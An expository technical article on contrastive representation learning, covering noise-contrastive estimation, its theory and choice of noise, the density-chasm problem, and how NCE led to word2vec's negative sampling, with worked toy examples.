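# Contrastive predictive coding and noise-contrastive estimation as ways to learn representations

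## The problem: learning useful features from unlabelled data

Representation learning turns raw data, such as pixels or sound samples, into shorter lists of numbers that make later tasks easier. Contrastive methods do this without human labels. During training, a network receives a real pair of observations, such as a stretch of speech and the moment that followed it, along with decoys, and has to pick out the real pair. Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) learns a probability density by distinguishing data from artificial noise, and contrastive predictive coding (CPC) learns features by picking the true future of a signal from a set of candidates.

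The *encoder* is a network g that turns an input x into a vector z = g(x). For example, x might be a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers, and z a vector of about a thousand numbers. Researchers call z the *representation* or *embedding* of x, and loosely call its contents features. Later tasks take z as input instead of x, so they can't use any information the encoder discards.

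### Why labels are not enough

The older way to get an encoder is supervised learning, which trains a network to classify images that people have labelled, such as those in ImageNet, and keeps its inner layers. This works, but the features fit the task that produced them. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) points out that a network trained to classify images tends to lose colour and the ability to count, which don't help with classification but are needed for writing captions. Features that are good for transcribing speech may likewise be poor for recognising the speaker. Labelled data is also limited because people have to write the labels one by one, whereas Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected two billion images from the web for *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*.

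Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues (2026) write in *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* that the strongest image encoders trained without labels now match or exceed supervised ones across a wide range of tasks. The encoder in *DINOv3* (2025) reached state-of-the-art results on many vision tasks with no further training of the encoder itself.

Unlabelled data still reflects human judgement. Lao (2026) observes in *Position* that photographers put the object in the middle of the frame and that dataset builders decide which pictures to keep. An image search for "cup" mostly returns cups with the handle on the right. These choices affect accuracy. Encoders from the DINO family became more accurate on ImageNet with more object-centred training images and less accurate with more generic ones.

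### What it costs to predict raw data

An obvious way to train a network without labels is to hide part of an image or a recording and have the network fill it in. Language models do this with text, where it works very well.

Pixels are different because an image can hold far more information than its label. Naming one of 1,024 equally likely classes takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, while the image may hold thousands, as van den Oord and colleagues note. Nearly everything a network must get right to predict pixels is therefore detail such as grain, lighting and the exact position of blades of grass. Sound has the same problem. A recording at 16 kHz has 160 samples in every 10 milliseconds, whereas identifying which of 41 speech sounds is being spoken takes at most log₂ 41 ≈ 5.4 bits.

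A simple loss such as squared error does not solve this problem. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the pixel-by-pixel average of the two outcomes, an image with a half-faded ball on each side, which never occurs. To avoid such averages, a model has to represent the whole distribution of possible futures in detail. Van den Oord and colleagues add that models that do this use their capacity to model relationships within the data and often ignore the context they were supposed to predict from.

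Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured the mismatch between the features needed to reconstruct images and those needed to classify them. They split images into components ordered by how much of the pixel variance each one explains, then trained classifiers on images rebuilt from only some of the components. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the top components, with 90% of the variance, gave 45% accuracy, while the bottom components, with only 20% of the variance, gave 55%. (The variance percentages add up to more than 100 because the two sets overlap.) A network that minimises reconstruction error learns the top components first and the useful ones last, if training goes on long enough. The effect depends on the data. For images without a background, reconstruction and classification relied on much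 the same components.

Predicting pixels also takes a lot of computation. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict small images one pixel at a time. The best balance between data and model size was over 400 pixels per network parameter, compared with about 20 word pieces per parameter for text. They project that this method would need about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to reach 80% accuracy on ImageNet. DINO, which compares representations instead of predicting pixels, reaches comparable accuracy with 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations, nearly 5,000 times fewer. The projection extrapolates far beyond their largest test, which used 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations, though their forecast for that test was close (46.39% accuracy predicted, 46.41% measured). They expect the method to become feasible within five years.

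Predicting pixels takes a lot of computation, but it can still produce useful features. Yang and colleagues improved the masked autoencoder, a network that sees part of an image and fills in the hidden patches. They hid larger blocks, since a network can fill in a single small patch by copying its neighbours, and they added layers to the part that generates the pixels, so that the encoder no longer had to do that work. Their encoder, with 631 million parameters, beat a DINOv3 encoder with 841 million at estimating depth in indoor scenes (error 0.268 against 0.320), and it matched or beat DINOv3 at 3D reconstruction and at outlining objects. These tasks depend on fine detail, so one would expect pixel prediction to help with them. The argument for contrastive learning is that many other tasks do not need that detail.

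### A toy example, and the quantities it illustrates

Let a context c take one of four values, A, B, C or D, each with probability 1/4. A future x then takes the same value as c with probability 0.7, and each of the other three values with probability 0.1. Multiplying by 1/4 gives the joint probabilities p(x, c):

| | x = A | x = B | x = C | x = D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = A | 0.175 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
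| c = B | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| c = C | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0.025 |
| c = D | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.175 |

Each column adds up to 0.175 + 3 × 0.025 = 0.25, so without knowledge of the context all four futures are equally likely.

For continuous data a *probability density* p(x) takes the place of such a table. It is never negative, its integral over a region gives the probability of landing there, and its integral over everything is 1. That last condition is a nuisance in practice. A neural network can easily give every x a positive score φ(x), but to make a density out of the scores one has to divide by their total:

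p(x) = φ(x) / Z, with Z = ∫ φ(x) dx

Z is the *normalising constant*, or partition function. Computing it takes three additions when there are four possible values. For greyscale images of only 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels each, the sum has 256¹⁰²⁴ terms, roughly a 1 followed by 2,466 zeros, which is too many to add up by brute force.

The *density ratio* compares how likely x is in a given context with how likely it is in general:

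r(x, c) = p(x|c) / p(x)

In the toy example, the ratio is 0.7 / 0.25 = 2.8 when x matches c and 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4 when it does not. A ratio of 1 would mean the context does not change the probability of x.

This ratio is what makes it possible to leave the detail alone. Suppose that x consists of a meaningful part u and some noise n, and that the noise has nothing to do with either u or the context. Then

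p(u, n|c) / p(u, n) = p(u|c) p(n) / (p(u) p(n)) = p(u|c) / p(u)

and the noise cancels. A model of p(x|c) has to account for every speck of grain, but a model of the ratio can do without any grain that the context does not predict.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one distribution p lies from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log (p(x) / q(x))

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes the answer. *Mutual information* (MI) is the KL divergence between the joint distribution and the one that would hold if x and c were independent. Equivalently, it is the average log density ratio over real pairs:

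I(x; c) = Σ p(x, c) log (p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c))) = Σ p(x, c) log r(x, c)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts to bits. The toy example has four matching cells and twelve others:

I = 4 × 0.175 × ln 2.8 + 12 × 0.025 × ln 0.4

= 0.7 × 1.0296 + 0.3 × (−0.9163)

= 0.7207 − 0.2749 = 0.446 nats, or 0.643 bits

The mutual information would be ln 4 = 1.386 nats (2 bits) if the future always equalled the context, and zero if the two were independent.

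### Classifiers, probes and agents

A *logistic* classifier decides between two classes. It computes a score s and turns it into a probability for the first class, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), which makes s the logarithm of the odds. For N options there is the *softmax*, with one score per option:

P(option i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Both usually train on the *cross-entropy* loss, which is −log of the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer, averaged over examples.

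In the toy example, a forecaster who ignores the context gives each future a probability of 1/4 and has an average loss of ln 4 = 1.386 nats. A forecaster who uses the true probabilities has an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.1 = 0.940 nats. The difference, 0.446 nats, equals the mutual information between the context and the future. An overconfident forecaster who gives 0.97 to a match and 0.01 to each alternative has an average loss of 1.403 nats, which is worse than ignoring the context. The true probabilities always give the lowest expected cross-entropy, and the whole contrastive approach relies on this.

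To find out what a representation contains, researchers commonly use a *linear probe*, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. They freeze the encoder and train only a softmax classifier on its output z, with scores sₖ = wₖ · z + bₖ, where wₖ and bₖ are the weights and offset for class k. The probe is deliberately weak, so its accuracy depends on how accessible the information is as well as on whether it is present. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019), a linear classifier given the raw pixels of the top halves of handwritten digits classifies about 85% correctly, and a small neural network about 94%. Both receive the same pixels, but the linear classifier can't use as much of the information in them. A good encoder makes that information accessible to a linear classifier.

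Features are used in two ways of training agents. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. In *imitation learning*, the agent receives no reward and learns a policy from recordings of someone doing the task well. In the simplest version, each recorded state is an input and the action that followed is its label.

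### Older forms of the idea

Ralph Linsker, at IBM, proposed the *infomax principle* in 1988: of the mappings g available to it, a network should implement the one that maximises I(x; g(x)), the mutual information between input and output. In *An Application of the Principle of Maximum Information Preservation to Linear Systems*, Linsker worked this out for linear filters and noted that nothing in the procedure reconstructs the input. The principle needs constraints because, with noise of fixed size, a filter can raise its information without limit by using larger weights, and a network that copied its input would score perfectly without learning useful features.

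*A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms* (Becker and Hinton, 1992) changed what a network's output should carry information about. The data were pairs of dot patterns, one for each eye, in which depth appears only as a small shift between the two patterns. Two small networks received neighbouring patches, and training pushed their outputs a and b to agree, so that each carried information about the other. Depth was the one thing the patches had in common, so the networks learned to represent it without labels or built-in knowledge of a third dimension.

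Plain agreement fails, though, as Becker and Hinton, in *Learning to Make Coherent Predictions in Domains with Discontinuities*, explain: both networks can output the same constant and agree perfectly about nothing. They therefore maximised

½ log (V(a + b) / V(a − b))

where V is the variance over the training examples. The outputs have to differ little from each other while varying a lot from one input to the next. If a and b are the same Gaussian signal plus independent noise, this expression is the mutual information between that signal and the average of the two outputs. Becker and Hinton drew the contrast with Linsker themselves: their method ignores whatever is not coherent across space.

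Tschannen and colleagues show that the information shared by two such outputs cannot exceed the information that the outputs together carry about the whole input, so the two-view version is a lower bound on infomax. In 2026, Seitzer and colleagues used the two-view version to derive their training method for an encoder with seven billion parameters, assuming that either view alone contains enough information for the later task. They call that assumption idealised, since whether it holds depends on the views and the task.

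Contrastive learning offers a practical way to capture the shared information by training a classifier to distinguish real pairs (x, c) from an equal number of decoy pairs, in which x is drawn independently of c. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given pair is real is p(x, c) / (p(x, c) + p(x) p(c)), which equals r / (1 + r). In the toy example, this is 2.8 / 3.8 = 0.737 for a matching pair and 0.4 / 1.4 = 0.286 for any other. Cross-entropy is lowest at the true probabilities, so a logistic classifier with score s(x, c) reaches the minimum only if exp(s(x, c)) = r(x, c). The best possible classifier therefore learns the density ratio from samples alone, without computing Z or predicting pixels.

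## Noise-contrastive estimation: learning a density by telling data from noise

The classifier learns the ratio of the data density to the noise density. If we choose a noise density we can compute, such as a Gaussian, we can multiply the learned ratio by it to get the data density. This is how NCE works. Its inventors wanted to fit densities, and its use for learning features came later.

### Why maximum likelihood fails

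Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a density, looks for the parameters θ that give the observed data the highest average log density. For a model with positive scores φ(x; θ) and normalising constant Z(θ), that average over T data points is

(1/T) Σ ln φ(xₜ; θ) − ln Z(θ)

Z changes with θ, so every training step must compute the integral again. Maximum likelihood cannot avoid this by replacing −ln Z(θ) with a free number c and learning it along with θ. (In this section, c is this number, not a context.) The derivative of the average log-likelihood with respect to c is 1 whatever the data, so raising c always raises the likelihood, and c grows without limit.

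### The method

Gutmann and Hyvärinen proposed an objective in which c can remain a free parameter in *Noise-contrastive estimation* (2010). Their longer paper, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012), gives the full theory.

Take T_d data points and draw νT_d noise samples from a known density p_n. Mix the two sets and pick a sample x at random. Before looking at x, one should consider noise ν times as likely as data. If the data followed the model p_m, then by Bayes' rule the probability that x is data would be

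h(x) = p_m(x) / (p_m(x) + ν p_n(x)), with ln p_m(x) = ln φ(x; θ) + c

This is a logistic classifier with the score ln φ(x; θ) + c − ln p_n(x) − ln ν. The density model sits inside the score, so training the classifier also fits the density. Training maximises the log-likelihood of the labels, divided by T_d:

J(θ, c) = (mean of ln h over the data) + ν × (mean of ln(1 − h) over the noise)

After training, φ(x; θ)eᶜ is the estimated density and c is an estimate of −ln Z. The derivative with respect to c shows why it no longer runs away:

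∂J/∂c = (mean of 1 − h over the data) − ν × (mean of h over the noise)

Increasing c raises h for every input, which improves the data term of the objective but worsens the noise term, so c settles where the two balance. Maximum likelihood has no noise term to keep c from growing.

NCE estimates Z(θ) only at the fitted parameters, not as a function of θ. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) calls this a pointwise estimate. It is enough to evaluate the likelihood of new samples. The N-way loss in the next section provides no such estimate because, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes, any constant in the score cancels.

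### Why the optimum is the data density

With unlimited samples, J becomes

∫ [p_d(x) ln h(x) + ν p_n(x) ln(1 − h(x))] dx

where p_d is the true density of the data. Suppose the model is flexible enough to take any positive value at each x. Then one can maximise the integrand separately at each point. Write a = p_d(x) and b = ν p_n(x). The derivative of a ln h + b ln(1 − h) is a/h − b/(1 − h), which is zero only at h = a/(a + b). The second derivative, −a/h² − b/(1 − h)², is negative, so this is the maximum. Therefore

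p_m(x) / (p_m(x) + ν p_n(x)) = p_d(x) / (p_d(x) + ν p_n(x))

and wherever p_n(x) > 0 it follows that p_m(x) = p_d(x). Nothing in the objective requires p_m to integrate to 1. It does so at the optimum because p_d does. If the model has only a few parameters, the same argument applies as long as some setting of them reproduces p_d.

The proof fails where p_n(x) = 0. There h(x) equals 1 for any positive p_m(x), so the objective is the same whatever positive density the model assigns. Gutmann and Hyvärinen give the example of data on the positive half of the line and noise on the negative half, where comparing the two teaches nothing about the data. The noise density must therefore be positive wherever the data density is. A Gaussian is positive everywhere, so it formally meets this condition for any data.

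### A Gaussian example

Let the data follow N(0, 1) and the noise N(0, 4), a Gaussian with variance 4, and let ν = 1. The true log odds are

ln p_d(x) − ln p_n(x) = ln 2 − 3x²/8 ≈ 0.693 − 0.375x²

The correct classifier gives a sample at x = 0 a probability of 0.667 of being data, because data are twice as common as noise there. The probability falls to 0.5 at x = ±1.36 and to 0.064 at x = 3.

Now pretend not to know how to normalise a Gaussian, and use the model ln p_m(x) = −λx²/2 + c. The classifier's score is then

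(1/8 − λ/2) x² + c + ½ ln(8π)

which is ordinary logistic regression on x². With enough samples, training finds a slope of −0.375 and an intercept of 0.693. Solving for the parameters gives λ = 1 and c = 0.693 − 1.612 = −0.919. This is −½ ln(2π), the right constant for a standard Gaussian, and no one had to integrate anything.

Here is what happens if c is too large by 1, so that the model's density is e ≈ 2.718 times too high everywhere:

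| | correct c | c too large by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| h at x = 0 | 0.667 | 0.845 |
| h at x = 3 | 0.064 | 0.157 |
| loss of a data point at x = 0 | 0.405 | 0.169 |
| loss of a noise point at x = 0 | 1.099 | 1.862 |
| mean of 1 − h over the data | 0.420 | 0.221 |
| mean of h over the noise | 0.420 | 0.600 |

Near x = 0 there are two data points for each noise point. The two data points together improve the objective by 0.473 nats and the noise point worsens it by 0.763, so the change makes the total worse. Over the whole line, the derivative ∂J/∂c is 0.221 − 0.600 = −0.379, so gradient steps bring c back down. At the correct value of c, the two averages are equal and the derivative is zero.

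### How accurate the estimates are

Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove that NCE is consistent, meaning that the estimates of θ and c converge to the true values as the number of data points grows with ν fixed. The proof requires that the noise covers the data, that J on a finite sample converges to its limit uniformly over the parameters, and that a matrix I_ν, defined below, has full rank, which roughly means that no two parameters have the same effect on the model.

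They also derive how large the error is. Let g(x) be the gradient of ln p_m(x) with respect to all the parameters, at their true values. Let P(x) = ν p_n(x) / (p_d(x) + ν p_n(x)) be the probability that the correct classifier gives to noise, and let I_ν be the average of P g gᵀ over the data. For large samples the error is approximately normal with mean zero and covariance Σ/T_d, where

Σ = I_ν⁻¹ − (1 + 1/ν) I_ν⁻¹ E[P g] E[P g]ᵀ I_ν⁻¹

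The factor P weights each data point's contribution to I_ν. A point that the classifier labels as data with near certainty has P close to 0 and adds almost nothing to I_ν, so only points that could have been noise are informative.

As ν grows, P approaches 1 everywhere and the choice of noise stops mattering. For a normalised model, Σ then approaches the inverse of the Fisher information, which is the variance of maximum likelihood and the lowest an unbiased estimator can reach. If the noise has the same distribution as the data, P is ν/(1 + ν) everywhere, and Σ for a normalised model is (1 + 1/ν) times that minimum, which is twice the minimum at ν = 1 and 1.1 times at ν = 10.

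Simulations agreed with the theory. One test used independent component analysis (ICA), in which each observation is a linear mixture of independent sources and the task is to recover the mixing matrix. With four sources and Gaussian noise, going from ν = 1 to ν = 10 cut the mean squared error for the matrix by 53%, and going to ν = 100 cut it by another 18%. Estimating c as well barely changed the error in the matrix. As the dimension grew, the error at a fixed ν increased relative to that of maximum likelihood, but ν did not have to grow exponentially. With up to 80 dimensions, a ν between half the dimension and the full dimension kept the error within about two to four times that of maximum likelihood.

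### Comparison with other methods

Several methods before NCE also avoided computing the integral exactly. *Monte Carlo maximum likelihood* estimates Z(θ) as the average of φ(x; θ)/p_n(x) over noise samples. *Contrastive divergence* follows an approximate gradient of the likelihood, using samples from short random walks that start at the data points and move towards the model's distribution. *Score matching* fits the slope of the log density with respect to x, which does not involve Z because Z does not depend on x.

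Gutmann and Hyvärinen compared error against computing time on ICA problems with ten dimensions and 8,000 observations, using 100 random mixing matrices. With Laplacian sources, which have a sharp peak and heavy tails, NCE had the best trade-off. The tails of the Gaussian noise were too light for these sources, but NCE was less affected by this than Monte Carlo maximum likelihood because h stays between 0 and 1, while the ratio φ/p_n can become very large. With the smoother logistic sources, NCE and Monte Carlo maximum likelihood did equally well, and contrastive divergence had a better trade-off than either. Score matching reached its level of accuracy about 20 times faster than NCE, although NCE could reach a lower error with a large enough ν.

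So the 2010 abstract's claim that NCE offers the best trade-off between computation and accuracy holds for some kinds of data. Even the 2012 comparison has some weaknesses. Score matching needs a smooth density, so Gutmann and Hyvärinen had to approximate the Laplacian peak, which probably explains the method's large errors there. But they tuned contrastive divergence using the true parameters, which gave it an advantage a real user wouldn't have. Their optimiser for NCE also went through all the data at every step, so small random batches might have made NCE faster.

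They then set ν = 10 and fitted a model with more than 50,000 parameters to 160,000 patches of wildlife photographs, each reduced to 160 numbers. Exact maximum likelihood was infeasible for such a model.

### Which noise to use

Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend noise that has a formula for its log density, is easy to sample, and resembles the data in some respect, such as covariance. They also recommend using as many noise samples as the computer can handle. The noise should resemble the data because if the two are too different, a classifier can tell them apart without learning much about the data. This suggests that the ideal noise would be the data distribution itself.

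Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022), in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, tested that idea and found it wrong in general. They considered normalised models and looked for the noise that gives the smallest error when the total number of samples, data and noise together, is fixed. If nearly all the samples are noise, or if the noise is already very close to the data, the best density is

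p_n(x) ∝ p_d(x) ‖I⁻¹ g(x)‖

where I is the Fisher information matrix. In other words, the noise should follow the data but concentrate where the log density is most sensitive to the parameters. For the variance of a standard Gaussian this becomes p_d(x) |x² − 1|. It has three humps and falls to zero at x = ±1, where a small change in the variance leaves the density as it was, so a sample there says nothing about the variance. If the noise has to be Gaussian too and ν = 1, its best variance is 3.84 times that of the data. The noise in the example above, with 4 times the variance, was therefore close to the best Gaussian choice for that task.

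The best proportion of noise is generally not one half either. In their Gaussian examples it was typically lower. One half is optimal when the noise distribution equals the data distribution. For a normalised model, this follows from the formula for Σ. With T samples in total, T_d is T/(1 + ν), so the error is proportional to (1 + ν)²/ν, which is 4 at ν = 1 and 12.1 at ν = 10. The figure of 1.1 given earlier for ν = 10 holds the number of data samples fixed and doesn't count the noise samples. If data are plentiful and computation is the limit, ν = 10 is a poor choice.

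A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), identifies a case in which the common intuition that noise should imitate the data is right. If only the normaliser is unknown, the best noise is the data distribution and the best proportion is one half. The derivative of ln p_m with respect to c is the same at every x, so no region is worth favouring. The researchers also acknowledge that one can't write down the optimal noise without knowing the density being learned, that it can be harder to sample than the data, and that its gain over noise that equals the data may be modest. Imitating the data remains reasonable advice because it is a good approximation to an optimum that can't be reached in practice.

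It is common to use Gaussian noise that matches only the mean and covariance of the data. Lee, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2022) proved in *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE* that this can make the optimisation problem exponentially worse conditioned as the dimension grows, even for very simple data. (In a badly conditioned problem, the loss is steep in some directions and almost flat in others.) The ICA simulations used the same kind of noise and showed no such problem in up to 80 dimensions. The two results are compatible because the proof shows that Gaussian noise fails for particular distributions, but the simulations don't guarantee that it will work for other data.

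### When noise and data barely overlap

If the noise comes from N(0, 1) and the data from N(10, 1), the true log ratio is 10x − 50. A classifier with the score 5x − 25 has the same boundary, x = 5, and an average loss below 0.00001 nats, which is excellent by any ordinary standard. But at x = 10, in the middle of the data, it gives a log ratio of 25 instead of 50, which understates the ratio by a factor of e²⁵, or 72 billion. The density implied by this score is a bell curve centred at 5 with a total mass of 0.0000037 instead of 1. The loss is still low because almost no samples fall between the noise and the data, where the wrong score would raise it noticeably.

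Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, named this the *density-chasm problem*. In their experiments it appeared when the KL divergence between the two densities exceeded about 20 nats. The divergence in the example is 50 nats, and in high dimensions it can easily reach hundreds. They showed that a limited sample is enough to cause the problem. On a one-dimensional task with a single parameter, where a grid search ruled out bad optimisation, 10,000 samples still gave an estimate far from the truth. Reducing the error linearly required exponentially more samples.

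If c is the only unknown, g is 1 and the formula for Σ gives the estimate of c a variance of (1/w − 1 − 1/ν)/T_d, where w = E[P] measures the overlap. In the earlier example, with noise of variance 4, w is 0.420 and 10,000 data points give a standard error of about 0.006. With the two Gaussians ten units apart, w is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, and even a standard error of 1 requires about 2.2 million data points. Chehab and colleagues showed in 2023 that the error for this task depends on an overlap of this kind and not, as Rhodes and colleagues had conjectured, on the KL divergence.

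More data would not fully solve the problem, because optimization can be slow even with unlimited samples. Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, with data and noise drawn from Gaussians of variance 1 whose means are R apart. The loss is ln 2 if the model starts out equal to the noise. Near the right answer, the loss is on the order of exp(−R²/8) and almost flat. Gradient descent with standard step sizes needs a number of steps exponential in R to get close, and Newton's method, which also uses the curvature, does no better.

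Their remedy has two parts. *Normalised gradient descent* uses only the direction of the gradient, not its size, so flat regions no longer slow it down. They also replace the logistic loss with an exponential one, which they call eNCE. With both changes, the number of steps for exponential families, a broad class that includes the Gaussians, grows only polynomially with the dimension and with the distance between the parameters of data and noise. In their experiments, normalised steps beat ordinary gradient descent with either loss. However, the exponential loss contains the density ratio, which is unbounded and can overflow. It also sacrifices some statistical accuracy, because the logistic loss gives the smallest large-sample error among a wide family of losses, a result of Uehara and colleagues (2018) that Chehab and colleagues report.

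Telescoping, the remedy of Rhodes and colleagues, changes the task. It splits the ratio into a chain,

p₀/p_m = (p₀/p₁) × (p₁/p₂) × … × (p_{m−1}/p_m)

where p₀ is the data density, p_m is here the noise, and the densities in between lead gradually from one to the other. Nobody has to write these down. To get a sample from stage k, one blends a data point with a noise sample, as √(1 − α_k²) x₀ + α_k x_m, with α_k rising from 0 to 1. A classifier learns each ratio between neighbours, which is a hard enough task to be informative, and the product of the ratios is the answer. On the one-dimensional problem, telescoping did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000.

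They also fitted densities to MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The table gives the estimated cost of encoding the images in bits per pixel, where lower is better:

| Noise | noise alone | single classifier (NCE) | telescoping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.01 | 2.01 | 1.35 |
| Gaussian copula (also fits each pixel's own distribution) | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.22 |
| spline flow (a neural density model) | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

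With Gaussian noise, NCE learned nothing beyond the noise distribution, while telescoping gained 0.66 bits per pixel, or about 360 nats per image. With the flow, the noise distribution already captured most of the data's structure, so the choice of method made little difference. Telescoping has no formal guarantee. Each classifier trains only on samples from its own two stages, but the product of their estimated ratios depends on all of them being accurate at the same x. Rhodes and colleagues saw no harm from this but thought it deserved more study.

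Later methods build on the same idea. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) uses a single multi-class classifier. Score-based methods make the chain continuous and obtain the log ratio by integrating its rate of change along a path from one density to the other. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) tries to reduce the computation this takes, but still calls the density chasm a central challenge.

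Another option is to make the noise from the data. *Conditional NCE* adds a small perturbation to each data point and trains the model to tell which of the two is the original. This keeps the noise close to the data, and Z cancels. *A Unified View on Learning Unnormalized Distributions via Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (Ryu, Shah and Wornell, 2024) shows that the method does not turn into score matching as the perturbation shrinks, contrary to a claim in earlier work, and that the variance of the estimate grows without bound unless there are enough perturbed copies of each point.

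Their wider result puts most of these methods into one family. Each fits the model ratio ρ = φ/(ν p_n) to the true ratio r = p_d/(ν p_n) by minimising the average over the noise of

f(r) − f(ρ) − f′(ρ)(r − ρ)

for some strictly convex function f. This gap between f and its tangent is never negative, and it is zero only when ρ = r. One choice of f gives the logistic loss of NCE and another gives eNCE. If one also rescales the model in a suitable way before comparing, maximum likelihood and its Monte Carlo version turn out to be special cases as well. For exponential families with bounded parameters and data, the common form let Ryu and colleagues prove how fast the errors shrink with a finite sample, which no one had done for almost any of these estimators. All of them still need noise that covers the data.

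A low classification loss is weak evidence that the estimated density ratio is accurate. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites experiments in which classifiers gave severely biased ratios when the distributions overlapped poorly or the two samples differed in size. Instead of p/q, it estimates 2p/(p + q), which can't exceed 2. This works well for comparing two distributions, but converting the estimate back to p/q near the upper limit greatly magnifies small errors. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) advises trusting the exponential of a classifier's score as a ratio only after separately checking its calibration.

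## The InfoNCE loss: picking the real sample out of many

NCE reached feature learning by way of language models. A language model gives the probability of the next word x in a context c, here the words before it:

p(x|c) = exp(s(x, c)) / Z(c), with Z(c) = Σ exp(s(x′, c)) over all words x′ in the vocabulary

Unlike a single density, a language model has a separate normalising constant for every context, so maximum likelihood needs a sum over the whole vocabulary for every word of training text. NCE avoids that sum. Later researchers wanted the word vectors more than the probabilities, so they dropped the parts of NCE needed only for estimating a density.

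### Language models without the sum

Mnih and Teh (2012), in *A fast and simple algorithm for training neural probabilistic language models*, used a model with a vector for each word. It combines the vectors of the context words linearly into a prediction of the next word's vector. The score s(x, c) is the dot product of that prediction with the vector of x, plus an offset for how common x is. The noise words came from the unigram distribution p_n, which draws each word as often as it occurs in the text. With k noise words per real word (the ν of the previous section), the classifier's log odds that a word is real are

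s(x, c) − ln(k p_n(x))

At first, the model stored a separate estimate of the normalising constant for each context. Fixing all of these constants to 1 later turned out to do no harm, probably because a model with so many parameters can make exp(s) add up to about 1 in every context without explicit normalisation.

They measured the results in perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per word. Guessing uniformly among the 10,000 words of their vocabulary gives a perplexity of 10,000, and lower is better. Maximum likelihood reached 163.5 in 21 hours. Each NCE run with unigram noise took about 1.5 hours:

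| Noise words per real word | 1 | 5 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity with unigram noise | 192.5 | 172.6 | 163.1 | 159.1 |
| Perplexity with uniform noise | 291.0 | 233.7 | 195.1 | 173.2 |

So 25 noise words were enough to match maximum likelihood if the noise resembled the data. Importance sampling, an older shortcut that estimates the gradient of ln Z(c) from weighted samples, diverged in nearly all the runs because some weights became extremely large. For a larger corpus of 48 million words, Mnih (2013) reported in a talk of the same title that NCE took one to two days on a single processor core, compared with an estimated one to two months for maximum likelihood.

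### Word2vec drops the noise correction

Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, wanted only the vectors. Their skip-gram model, part of the word2vec software, takes a word c and predicts the words x that occur near it. Every word has two vectors, v for its role as context and u for its role as neighbour, and the score is u_x · v_c. Their *negative sampling* objective for one real pair and k noise words x₁, …, x_k is

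ln σ(u_x · v_c) + Σᵢ ln σ(−u_xᵢ · v_c), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Negative sampling is NCE without the term ln(k p_n(x)). It needs only the noise words themselves, whereas NCE also needs the probability of each one.

*Notes on Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling* (Dyer, 2014) shows that the two objectives agree only if the noise is uniform and k equals the size of the vocabulary, since k p_n(x) is then 1. Otherwise, a softmax over the scores does not estimate p(x|c), and the result is no longer a language model.

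The vectors were still good. Mikolov and colleagues tested them on analogies such as "Germany is to Berlin as France is to what?" and took the word whose vector was closest to Berlin − Germany + France as the answer. With five noise words per real one, negative sampling got 59% right and NCE got 53%, and both trained for 38 minutes.

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), worked out what the scores estimate instead. Suppose the noise words follow the unigram distribution, and collect all the terms of the objective that involve one particular pair (x, c). With t = u_x · v_c, they are proportional to

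p(x, c) ln σ(t) + k p(x) p(c) ln(1 − σ(t))

This has the form a ln h + b ln(1 − h), which is largest at h = a/(a + b), as in the proof for NCE. Since σ(t)/(1 − σ(t)) = eᵗ, the best value is eᵗ = a/b, or

u_x · v_c = ln [p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c))] − ln k = ln r(x, c) − ln k

The log density ratio of a single pair is also called *pointwise mutual information*. In the toy example with k = 5, a matching pair would score 1.03 − 1.61 = −0.58 and any other pair would score −0.92 − 1.61 = −2.53. Changing k shifts all scores by the same amount.

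Dropping the correction therefore changed the target from ln p(x|c) to the log ratio. The log ratio suits feature learning because the ratio is close to 1 for a word like "the", which is probable near almost any word and so gives little information about the context.

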